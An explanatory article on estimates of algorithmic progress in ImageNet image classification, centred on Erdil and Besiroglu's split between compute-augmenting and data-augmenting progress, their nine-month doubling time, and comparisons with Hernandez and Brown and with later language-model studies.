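# Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting algorithmic progress in image classification

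## How can better algorithms be counted as extra compute or extra data?

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "balloon" or "German shepherd". Programs became much better at this between 2012 and 2022, as researchers used far more computing power, trained on more pictures, and invented better algorithms, meaning better network designs and training methods. Algorithms have no natural unit, unlike computing power and pictures. To compare all three, researchers usually estimate how much extra computing power, or how many extra pictures, an older algorithm would have needed to do as well as a newer one.

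In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (December 2022), also titled *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, applied that trick to a decade of published results. They wrote the paper because nobody had a good idea of how much AI progress came from algorithms, computing power and data respectively. They also saw a flaw in the best-known earlier estimate, from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). They estimated that better algorithms had acted mostly like extra computing power, equivalent to doubling the available compute about every nine months.

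### ImageNet and the units

The pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that online workers sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. Researchers usually use the name to mean the subset used in a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and separate images for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions took part in the first five years. Everyone trained on the same pictures and faced the same hidden test, so scores from 2012 and 2017 can be compared directly.

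The contest counted an answer as correct if the right class was among a model's five best guesses. By that measure, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Erdil and Besiroglu used the stricter top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the first guess is right. Both studies use AlexNet as their reference point. This neural network from the University of Toronto won the contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, and its top-1 accuracy is about 63%.

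Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Most papers don't report it, so others have to estimate it in one of two ways. The first is to calculate it from the speed of the hardware and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, which gives a total of about 5 × 10^17 operations.

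The other way is to count the operations directly. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* starts with the operations needed to run one image through the network (the forward pass) and multiplies them by three, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, takes about twice as many. It then multiplies by the number of images and the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. For AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown's software counted 0.77 billion operations per image, apparently treating each multiplication and the addition after it as a single operation. Doubling that count and applying the method to 90 epochs of 1.28 million images gives 5.3 × 10^17 operations. The two estimates agree more closely than one should usually expect, since Epoch AI measured chips running at anything from 30% to 75% of their peak.

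Effective compute combines the amount of compute used with the quality of the algorithm. If a 2018 algorithm needs one unit of compute to match what a 2012 algorithm does with 25, then each unit used with the 2018 algorithm counts as 25 units in 2012 terms. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* likens this to adjusting dollars for inflation. Similarly, effective data is the number of training images an older algorithm would have needed to get the same result.

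### Fixing the accuracy and counting the savings

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, directly measured how much compute better algorithms save. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which a standard re-implementation of AlexNet reaches. They trained public versions of well-known later designs with mostly default settings and noted the epoch at which each first reached the target. They then multiplied the number of epochs by the images per epoch and the operations per image to get the training compute each design needed.

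AlexNet itself needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a Google design from 2019, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. It therefore made about 22 times fewer passes through the training data, with half the operations per image, for a 44-fold saving in compute. Over seven years, the required compute halved roughly every 16 months. Moore's law, the trend of cheaper hardware, would have delivered an 11-fold saving over the same period.

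Hernandez and Brown call the drop in epochs "data efficiency", which is confusing because a model that needs fewer passes still trains on the same 1.28 million distinct pictures. It saves compute. Their experiment doesn't test whether newer algorithms could work with fewer pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu set out to test this.

The 44-fold figure is also less certain than it looks, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledged. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its training had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold. By contrast, a smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) often raised the measured savings of the newer models two- to fourfold while barely changing their final accuracy.

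Erdil and Besiroglu's objection is to the target itself. Pick an easy one, and early models can reach it with a modest increase in compute, so better algorithms seem to have saved little. Pick one near the current record, and a 2012 design might need an absurd amount of compute to get there, or might never get there at all, in which case algorithms seem to account for nearly everything. In an appendix they work out how quickly the required compute halves for a range of targets:

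| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time of the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The estimate changes more than tenfold from top to bottom, which is a fair reason not to trust any single target. But about two thirds of the drop comes in the last step, from 84% to 88%, and the halving time shortens by only a month between 60% and 80%. This fits an earlier check by Hernandez and Brown, who repeated their measurement at the level of ResNet-50, a 2015 design with a top-1 accuracy of about 76%, and found a halving time of 17 months, compared with 16 for AlexNet.

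It also means the choice of target cannot explain most of the gap between the two studies. At 60%, slightly below AlexNet's own score, Erdil and Besiroglu get less than eight months where Hernandez and Brown got sixteen. They offer a second reason for the gap. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented the old models with recent software, and several years of improvements in the underlying libraries may have made their AlexNet better than the original, which would reduce the measured progress.

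Measured progress can depend on the choice of baseline algorithm as well as the accuracy target. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, later applied the same kind of measurement to language models. Their *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that when the savings from an innovation grow with scale, progress can look exponential against one baseline algorithm and be zero against another.

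### Two curves multiplied together

Estimating the whole relationship between inputs and accuracy avoids the need for a fixed target. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) began to do this in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They collected ImageNet results from published papers and fitted a line relating error to compute, both on logarithmic scales. In one variant, they added a time trend to represent better algorithms and found that three years of it was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or a doubling about every eleven months. This is much closer to the later estimate of nine months than to the estimate of sixteen months. Their equation did not include the amount of training data, so the time trend could also reflect any benefit of larger datasets that compute did not capture.

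Erdil and Besiroglu extended that dataset and wrote down an equation with room for both inputs:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here C stands for effective compute, D for effective data, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1 as x grows. The two quantities inside the curves are

C = a1 + aYear × (Year − 2012) + aCompute × log(compute)

D = b1 + bYear × (Year − 2012) + bData × log(data)

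with compute and data expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet both logarithms are therefore zero, and so are both year terms, which leaves σ(a1) × σ(b1) as its predicted accuracy. With the fitted values that is about 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the true 63%.

Because accuracy is the product of the two curves, it can't exceed either one. With unlimited compute, σ(C) goes to 1 and accuracy stops at σ(D), which is again 86% for a 2012 algorithm with AlexNet's training set. No amount of compute would take such a model to 88%, so the compute saved by better algorithms at that target has no finite value. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation attributes this kind of failure to a shortage of data, whereas a fixed-target study would just report an enormous saving.

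The year terms are where algorithms become extra compute or extra data. Take the line for C and pull the year inside the logarithm:

C = a1 + aCompute × log( compute × e^((aYear / aCompute) × (Year − 2012)) )

Nothing has changed except the arrangement, but now the calendar appears as a multiplier on compute. If aYear is positive, a model from 2016 behaves exactly as a 2012 model would with its compute multiplied by e^(4 × aYear / aCompute). That is what compute-augmenting progress means. The multiplier doubles every log(2) × aCompute / aYear years, and this ratio is the source of the nine-month figure. The same rearrangement of D turns a positive bYear into a multiplier on the training set, or data-augmenting progress. (It has nothing to do with "data augmentation", the practice of flipping, cropping or recolouring training images.)

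The doubling time depends on two coefficients, and a small aCompute shortens it just as a large aYear does. If accuracy responds only weakly to compute, it would take a large increase in compute to match even a modest yearly gain from better algorithms.

This odd-looking product is close to a standard scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its inputs grow. When x is large, σ(x) is nearly 1 − e^(−x). Substitute that into both curves, multiply out and drop the tiny cross term, and what remains is

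error ≈ e^(−C) + e^(−D) = A / compute^aCompute + B / data^bData

where A and B shrink a little each year if aYear and bYear are positive. Compare the law in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models to find out how best to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

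In their formula, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the number of words or word fragments it trains on, and E is the error that would remain with infinite parameters and data. Erdil and Besiroglu replace model size with compute and leave out E, so accuracy in their equation approaches 100% as compute and data grow without limit, even though some ImageNet labels are wrong.

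They also let A and B change with time. Hoffmann and colleagues did not need to do this because they trained all their models themselves. The approximate form is close to the full logistic version for strong models but not for weak ones. For AlexNet, it gives an error of 58%, while the full version gives 39%. The logistic version's S-shaped curves keep predictions between 0 and 100% across a decade in which accuracy went from mediocre to nearly perfect.

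### Separating years from budgets

Compute budgets grew over time, so a later model usually had both more compute and better algorithms. If every lab had raised its compute at exactly the same pace, no statistical method could separate the two. They can be separated because labs differ. Suppose two models from 2017 used the same training set but differed tenfold in compute. Since the year is the same, the gap in their accuracy is evidence about aCompute. If a model from 2014 and one from 2019 had similar budgets and data, compute can't explain the gap in their accuracy, so that gap is evidence about the year terms. Fitting the equation amounts to making all such comparisons at once.

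That still leaves two year terms, and both of them say that later is better. How could one tell whether the calendar has been acting on compute or on data? The answer lies in which models improved the most. For a model with fixed inputs, the equation implies that accuracy grows each year at a proportional rate of

aYear × (1 − σ(C)) + bYear × (1 − σ(D))

Each kind of progress matters in proportion to how far its own curve is below its maximum of 1. For a model with plenty of images but little compute, σ(C) might be 0.70 and σ(D) 0.95. The weights are then 0.30 and 0.05, and compute-augmenting progress counts for six times as much as data-augmenting progress of the same size. For a model with plenty of compute but few images, data-augmenting progress counts for more. So models short of compute should have gained the most over the decade if algorithmic progress was mostly compute-augmenting,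 and models short of data should have gained the most if it was mostly data-augmenting.

This comparison is more delicate than the one between years and budgets. It needs models with unusual combinations of compute and data, but more than half of the models in the study trained on the same 1.28 million images.

### The 124 models and the fit

The final dataset has 124 models. The equation uses each model's publication year, top-1 accuracy, training set size and estimated training compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the compute from the original papers by the two routes described above. Where they had to work from hardware and could not find out how close the chips had run to peak speed, they often assumed 30%.

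They set three rules for which models to include. They took at most three of the best models from any one paper, which keeps a single lab's large family of near-identical networks from dominating the fit. They left out re-implementations of earlier models because of unreliable reported scores and the software problem they had raised against Hernandez and Brown. They also left out models that came from neural architecture search, where a program tries out many designs and keeps the best, on the grounds that such models probably scale differently. Taken at face value, that last rule excludes EfficientNet-b0, the model that raises Hernandez and Brown's saving from 25-fold to 44-fold, so the two studies overlap less than their shared benchmark suggests.

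The equation is too simple to fit every data point exactly, so Erdil and Besiroglu add a noise term to the log-odds of accuracy, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than to accuracy itself. On the log-odds scale, a step from 95% to 96% is more than five times as large as one from 60% to 61%. This seems right for a benchmark where the last few percentage points are the hardest to gain, and it prevents the noise from pushing a prediction above 100%.

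Including the size of the noise, there are seven numbers to estimate. They are hard to determine even from 124 points, because a change in one coefficient can offset a change in another. For example, somewhat more progress on compute and somewhat less on data may match the results almost as well. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the likelihood, which measures how well a set of values explains the data, often had several peaks that were far apart and fitted about equally well. Searches that start from different values can end on different peaks, which may imply quite different histories of the field.

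The analysis therefore uses priors, which are assumptions, made before looking at the data, about which values of a coefficient are plausible. Priors would hardly affect the outcome if there were thousands of varied models, but with only 124 they steer the fit away from solutions that match the data but imply unbelievable rates of progress. As a result, the estimates partly reflect the analysts' assumptions, especially for the coefficients with the least data.

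To check how precisely the data determined the estimate, the researchers also used the bootstrap, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and fitting the equation to each. Depending on the version of the equation, between 2% and 5% of these fits ended up on one of the other peaks. These few extreme values distort ordinary standard errors so much that they are useless, so the researchers report asymmetric intervals, such as 4 to 25 months around the nine-month estimate.

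The equation also gives aYear and bYear a single value each for the whole decade. Erdil and Besiroglu considered giving each year its own level of algorithmic quality, which would have shown whether progress came in bursts. They decided against it because most of their models date from the later years, so estimates for the early years would have been mostly noise. They therefore assumed a steady pace, and they warn against reading their result as evidence that algorithms improved at a constant rate.

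## How much progress did the model find, and of which kind?

Erdil and Besiroglu found that models got much better at using compute over the decade. They found hardly any sign that models got better at using data. Four coefficients carry that result:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| aYear | yearly rise in C from better algorithms | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
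| aCompute | rise in C when compute grows 2.72-fold | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| bYear | yearly rise in D from better algorithms | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| bData | rise in D when the training set grows 2.72-fold | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The 2.72 is e, since the equation uses natural logarithms. The first two estimates are nearly equal, so a year of better algorithms helped a model about as much as 2.8 times the compute would have. The interval for bYear includes zero, so newer algorithms may have used data only as well as old ones did, or even slightly worse.

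The ends of these intervals are rough. They are labelled 95% in the paper's table but 90% in its text, and they come from only 100 bootstrap samples. The two or three most extreme fits on each side therefore determine where a 95% interval ends, so the few fits that landed on other peaks of the likelihood could have moved the ends a long way.

### From coefficients to a doubling time

Dividing aYear by aCompute gives the growth rate of effective compute. The published rate is about 101% a year in log terms (interval 25% to 215%). Dividing bYear by bData gives the growth rate of effective data, published as about 38% a year (interval −47% to 134%). The rounded coefficients in the table give 103% and 30% instead, presumably because the published rates are averages over the bootstrap samples.

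These growth rates are in log terms. A log growth rate of 101% means that effective compute multiplied by e^1.01, or about 2.7, every year, which is ordinary growth of 174%. Ordinary growth of 101% would mean that it only about doubled each year. The two measures nearly agree for small rates, and even the 38% log rate for data is only 46% in ordinary terms.

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the log growth rate, which for effective compute comes to

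0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years

or 8.1 months. The paper reports 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4, and this is the source of the "nine months" that others quote. It is longer because it is the mean of the doubling times in the bootstrap samples, and slow samples pull that mean up. Suppose that one sample gave a growth rate of 50% and another 150%. Their average rate is 100%, which means doubling every 8.3 months, but their own doubling times are 16.6 and 5.5 months, which average 11.1.

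Later work quotes the same estimate in other units. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives it as a log growth rate of 0.92 a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, both use 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Both figures mean that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year.

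### Ten years of algorithms on AlexNet's budget

The rate of compute-augmenting progress, 101%, is less than three times the rate of data-augmenting progress, 38%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that these rates can't show which kind of progress did more for accuracy, because a small gain in effective data might help a lot when a model is short of data.

The equation can be used to estimate the effect of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2022 with AlexNet's compute and training images held fixed. The paper doesn't include this example; the figures below come from putting its rounded coefficients into the equation.

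| Use of compute | Use of data | Predicted top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2012 | 60.7% |
| 2022 | 2012 | 79.0% |
| 2012 | 2022 | 62.2% |
| 2022 | 2022 | 81.0% |

Ten years of better algorithms add 20.3 percentage points. The split between the two kinds of progress depends slightly on which is applied first. If compute-augmenting progress is applied first, it adds 18.3 points, and data-augmenting progress then adds 2.0. In the opposite order, data-augmenting progress adds 1.5 points and compute-augmenting progress adds 18.8. Each kind adds slightly more when applied second because the equation multiplies the two curves, so a gain on one adds more when the other is higher.

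The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over both orders, since neither is the right one. It attributes 18.6 points to compute-augmenting progress and 1.8 to data-augmenting progress, or about 91% and 9% of the total.

So a growth rate less than three times as high produced ten times the gain in accuracy. One reason is that extra data raises accuracy only slightly in the fitted equation. Doubling AlexNet's compute would add 1.8 points to its predicted accuracy, while doubling its training images would add 0.4. Over the ten years, the point estimates multiply AlexNet's effective compute by about 30,000 and its effective data by about 20, and the increase in effective data adds less than two points.

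AlexNet also had more to gain from compute-augmenting algorithms than from data-augmenting ones. Unlimited compute would take the 2012 model to its ceiling of about 86% accuracy, but unlimited data would take it only to about 71%.

### Sharing out the gains between real models

Real models differ in their compute and usually in their training data too, which makes three causes to share the credit among: algorithms, compute and data. There are six orders in which to switch from the old model's values to the new one's. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six for eleven pairs of well-known models, then split the algorithms' share into its two kinds. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

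| From → to | Algorithms, as extra compute | Algorithms, as extra data | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 5.2% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet → ViT-H/14 | 38.3% | 5.4% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 20.5% | 4.4% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 → ViT-e | 24.2% | 6.1% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

ResNeXt-101 is a 2016 successor to ResNet-50. BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are later Google models pretrained on image collections far larger than ImageNet.

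Across the eleven pairs, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement, more compute for 29% to 50%, and more data for up to 28%. Algorithms contributed the most in the early years. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were both trained on the standard ImageNet images, so data accounts for none of the improvement between them, and compute had not yet grown much. Compute and data account for more of the improvement in later pairs.

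A short calculation reproduces the near tie between algorithms and compute in the second row. ViT-H/14 took about 4 × 10^21 operations to train, according to *GATE*, or roughly 8,000 times as many as AlexNet. That increase in compute raises C by 0.154 × ln(8,000), or 1.38. Eight years of better algorithms, up to 2020, raise it by nearly as much: 8 × 0.159, or 1.27.

Erdil and Besiroglu summarize the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This describes the change from AlexNet to the big Google models fairly well, though it slightly understates data's share. It is less accurate for the later years. For the six pairs that start from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101, data accounts for between 21% and 28%, and algorithms for no more than about 35%.

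The table of shares also contains a mistake. It gives the fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 percentage points, but its figures for AlexNet to ViT-e (27.6) and ResNet-50 to ViT-e (13.8) imply a fall of 13.8. The shares seem unaffected, since they come from the fitted equation, not that column. Measuring improvement in log-odds instead of percentage points changes each share by less than three percentage points.

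The paper reports that compute-augmenting algorithmic progress explains four to eleven times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress. The ratio is highest for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and lowest for that from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e. It falls because the compute-augmenting share shrinks while the data-augmenting share stays between 4% and 6%.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that growing compute budgets reduced the need for algorithms that save compute, and the equation is consistent with this. By the time of ViT-H/14, the compute curve σ(C) had reached about 0.97, and its maximum is 1, so no algorithm that saves compute could raise it much further.

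The ranking of compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress is uncertain, because the intervals for their growth rates overlap widely. The central estimate for effective compute, 101% a year, lies inside the interval for effective data. The tables of shares give no intervals, which makes a figure like "5.2%" look far more exact than it is.

In the AlexNet example, the ranking of the two kinds of progress could reverse within these intervals. If aYear is at the bottom of its interval and nothing else changes, ten years of compute-augmenting progress alone adds 4.6 points. If bYear is instead at the top of its interval, ten years of data-augmenting progress alone adds 5.6 points. Both extremes at once may well fit the 124 models badly, and overlapping intervals don't show that the two rates are equal. The paper doesn't report an interval for the difference between the two kinds of progress,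 which would be needed to know how likely the reverse ranking is.

### Nine months against sixteen

Over ten years, doubling every nine months, as estimated here, would multiply effective compute by about 10,000, compared with about 180 for the sixteen-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown estimated earlier.

Even so, the two estimates are consistent, as Erdil and Besiroglu say, because sixteen months falls inside their interval of 4 to 25 months. But this owes as much to the width of the interval as to the closeness of the estimates. Over ten years, a doubling time of 25 months multiplies effective compute by less than 30, while one of 4 months multiplies it by more than a billion. Epoch AI also gives an 80% interval for the same estimate, from 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or doubling times of roughly 5 to 15 months, which just excludes sixteen. Sixteen months is therefore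 on the slow side of what the model allows, but not ruled out. Hernandez and Brown gave no interval for their estimate.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for finding faster progress than the earlier study. One is the choice of target, which explains little of the gap. The other, they argue, is that their method captures the gains from better software libraries for running neural networks on graphics chips, which the earlier study missed by running old designs on new software.

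Faster libraries may not affect either study much. Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than hours, so a library that performs the same operations in half the time leaves their count unchanged. They also say that they left out gains from better use of the chips. The newer study measures compute in operations too, but faster software could affect its estimates where the researchers estimated compute from training time and assumed that chips ran at 30% of peak speed. If the chips used for later models ran closer to peak, those models used more compute than the dataset records, and the equation would count the difference as algorithmic progress.

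But that effect is too small to explain the whole gap. Over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied, doubling every nine months would have cut the required compute about 650-fold, but they measured a 44-fold cut, which is smaller by a factor of about 15. Going from 30% of peak speed to 75%, the highest that Epoch AI measured, accounts for a factor of only 2.5, and only for models whose compute was estimated from training time.

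New software could also have made the re-implemented AlexNet learn better, not just run faster. Hernandez and Brown believed that their version initialized its weights more sensibly than the original, which would make later progress look smaller. But their version reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, below the 83.0% in the original AlexNet paper, though the two figures may come from different testing methods. Their version is therefore unlikely to be many times more efficient than the original.

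Hernandez and Brown had their own reasons to think that sixteen months was too slow. Researchers had tuned the later designs for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so better tuning could only have increased the compute savings. The measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the advance that AlexNet made over earlier methods. They thought the savings might be 100-fold or more when a new ability first appears, because older methods would have needed enormous amounts of compute to match it.

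The type of study may matter more than any of this. Thompson and colleagues, who found a doubling time of eleven months, also fitted a time trend to published results. Published models differ in many ways besides their year and inputs, such as how carefully their makers tuned them for ImageNet. A fitted time trend includes the effect of any such difference that improved steadily over the decade. Retraining old and new designs with mostly default settings removes some of these differences, which would make progress look slower.

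## How far can the split between compute and data be trusted?

The evidence that algorithms mostly saved compute is weaker than the evidence that they improved quickly. More than half of the models used the same training set, so comparing those models with each other can't show the effect of more data. The equation also uses the calendar year as its only measure of how good an algorithm is, and it assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale.

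### Too few training sets

The models with more data mostly got it through pretraining, where a lab first trained the network on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The equation counts an image from another dataset the same as one from ImageNet. In replies to readers, the researchers said they had tried adding a term for how well learning transfers between datasets, but it worked no better.

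When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the equation without priors, the data-scaling coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of the bootstrap samples. Their priors are centred on zero, but are unlikely to have caused the near-zero estimate for bYear. If their reported spread of 0.09 is a variance, as their wording implies, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3. That is about nine times the standard error of bYear, so the prior has little effect on the estimate.

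An appendix to their paper shows predictions for hypothetical models, in which those with plenty of data and little compute improve faster over the years than those with plenty of compute and little data. These predictions come from the fitted equation, so they are not a separate test of it.

The equation also assumes that algorithms and compute are substitutes: doubling the quality of the algorithm always does as much as doubling the compute. The researchers told readers that they had not inferred this from the data. Perhaps the two are partly complements, so that a brilliant algorithm achieves little on a tiny budget. Economists often describe such cases with a formula like

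output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is compute, A is the quality of the algorithm, and a lower ρ makes it harder for one to replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the output becomes √(C × A), which matches the equation's assumption. Compare that with ρ = −1. If C is 1 and A is 1.2, the two versions give 1.095 and 1.091, which are nearly impossible to tell apart in noisy data. If C is 1 and A is 100, they give 10 and 2. Labs tend to keep compute and algorithms in balance, so their results say little about ρ.

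For this reason the researchers warned against using the equation for unusual combinations of data, compute and algorithms, such as 2022 algorithms on AlexNet's budget. The equation gives 81% accuracy for that earlier example, but a real model might score much lower. Methods designed for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and few people try to make new algorithms work well on small budgets.

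### What ImageNet accuracy leaves out

The researchers estimated that 1% to 2% of ImageNet images have the wrong label, which creates an error floor that the equation ignores. They thought this mattered little for measuring past progress, since the best models were only slightly above 90% accuracy. It could matter more for the split between compute and data. At 90% accuracy, a 2% floor is a fifth of the remaining error. Many of the models closest to the floor had extra pretraining data, so ignoring the floor could make extra data look less useful than it was.

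Some progress may also be specific to ImageNet. The researchers pointed to experiments on adversarially robust training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. This training lowers accuracy on ImageNet, but the resulting models do better on more varied tasks after further training. Optimizing for ImageNet accuracy can therefore make a model less useful for other tasks, and the equation would still count the gain in accuracy as algorithmic progress. The researchers called ImageNet a bad benchmark but used it because better ones were too recent to have scores for older models.

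### The opposite pattern in language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found a similar overall pace, with the compute needed for a fixed result halving about every eight months. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the published version gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

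Their split looks like the reverse of the one for vision:

| From → to | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) → GPT-2 (2019) | 42.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | 21.8% |
| RNN (2012) → GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |

Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) process text one word at a time, and the LSTM is an improved RNN. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are OpenAI models built on the transformer, a later design that processes many words in parallel. Ho and colleagues compared twelve pairs, and in all of them better use of data contributed roughly seven or eight times as much as better use of parameters.

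This doesn't directly contradict the vision result, because splitting progress between parameters and data is different from splitting it between compute and data. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. If the model stays the same size, an algorithm that needs half the text also needs half the compute. Ho and colleagues therefore add the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data to get the growth rate of effective compute. Their rounded coefficients give about 6% a year for parameters and 90% for data, in log terms. At the combined rate of 96%, effective compute doubles every 8.7 months, close to their median of 8.4.

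The vision equation has separate inputs for compute and data, so a method that needs fewer passes over the same images counts as saving compute. Some of what counts as better use of data in the language study could therefore count as compute-augmenting progress in the vision study.

The split for language models is fragile. Neither of its two coefficients on year differs significantly from zero, and they are negatively correlated, so in bootstrap samples where one is high, the other tends to be low. Their combined effect is much more certain than either one alone. When Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer, the central estimate for progress in using parameters turned negative.

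In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led to most of the gains being attributed to parameters instead. The overall rate was much more stable. The vision equation also has two year terms that can partly substitute for each other, so its split could be similarly sensitive to the fitting procedure. The vision paper doesn't report how its two estimates vary together.

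### Better data or better use of it

Even a reliable estimate of data efficiency wouldn't show whether a newer model needs less text because its algorithm learns more from each word or because the text itself is better. Ho and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish these two explanations.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly with small language models. They trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as 12 times the compute would have, while switching to the newer recipe was equivalent to only 3.7 times the compute. The two gains overlapped somewhat, so using the newest text and recipe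 together was equivalent to about 15 times the compute over six years, or 1.57-fold growth a year. This is well below the 44 times that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would suggest.

Millidge (2025) makes a similar case for language models generally in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but notes signs that new designs and training methods have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's experiment may overstate the role of data for the largest models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may benefit from almost any text.

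This problem is smaller in vision because the training set is fixed. Better images can't explain differences between models trained on the same 1.28 million images. The problem returns for models pretrained on extra data, because the equation doesn't account for the quality of those extra images.

### When better algorithms come with bigger budgets

The equation assumes that all labs in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that this can badly distort the results. When two models from the same year differ in compute but not in data, the equation attributes the gap in accuracy to compute. But if the lab with the bigger budget also has better algorithms, they account for part of the gap. The equation then overestimates the effect of compute and so underestimates the rate of algorithmic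 progress.

Algorithm quality and scale can also be negatively correlated. A lab with excellent algorithms may already have the best model and see no need to spend more, while its rivals scale up to catch up. Compute then looks less useful than it is, and algorithmic progress looks faster than it is. Whitfill shows that the bias in the estimated rate of progress has the opposite sign to the correlation between algorithm quality and scale.

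The derivation uses a simplified language model in which only data limits performance. Its result can be written as

estimated rate = (r − k × s) / (1 + k)

where r is the true rate of progress and s is the yearly growth of training data, both in log terms. The number k is positive if labs with unusually large datasets for their time also have unusually good algorithms, and negative if they have unusually poor ones. It must be above −1 for the sign rule to hold. Suppose that r is 45% and s is 50%. If k is 0.2, the estimated rate is 29%, and if k is −0.2, it is 69%.

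Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from the language study, setting the true rate at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much algorithm quality varies between labs, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests which way the bias runs for language models. Selection can't affect experiments in which researchers train all the models themselves with the same algorithm. These experiments give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the language study could overstate progress about ninefold. In the 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

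Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. To do so, k would have to be about −0.89. With that value and the estimated rate of 90%, the formula implies that algorithms improved only if training sets grew by less than about 12% a year, and language models' training sets grew much faster. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation, that most of their models fall in a range of compute where quite different scaling laws have similar slopes.

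Whitfill says that the general problem applies to almost all estimates from observational data, which would include the vision study, but gives no figure for ImageNet. The bias could also differ between compute and data. Google's largest vision models combined huge image collections with new designs, which would make data-augmenting progress look slower than it was. Researchers with small budgets may have got their models published only when their algorithms were unusually good, which would make compute-augmenting progress look faster than it was. If both happened, the true split is less lopsided than the published one. This is speculation, but the vision study cannot rule it out.

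### Savings that grow with scale

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some algorithms are better at any size, while others help only with more compute. They cite experiments by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training methods more than halved its error rate without extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer, the type of model that includes ViT-H/14, did poorly with the same compute.

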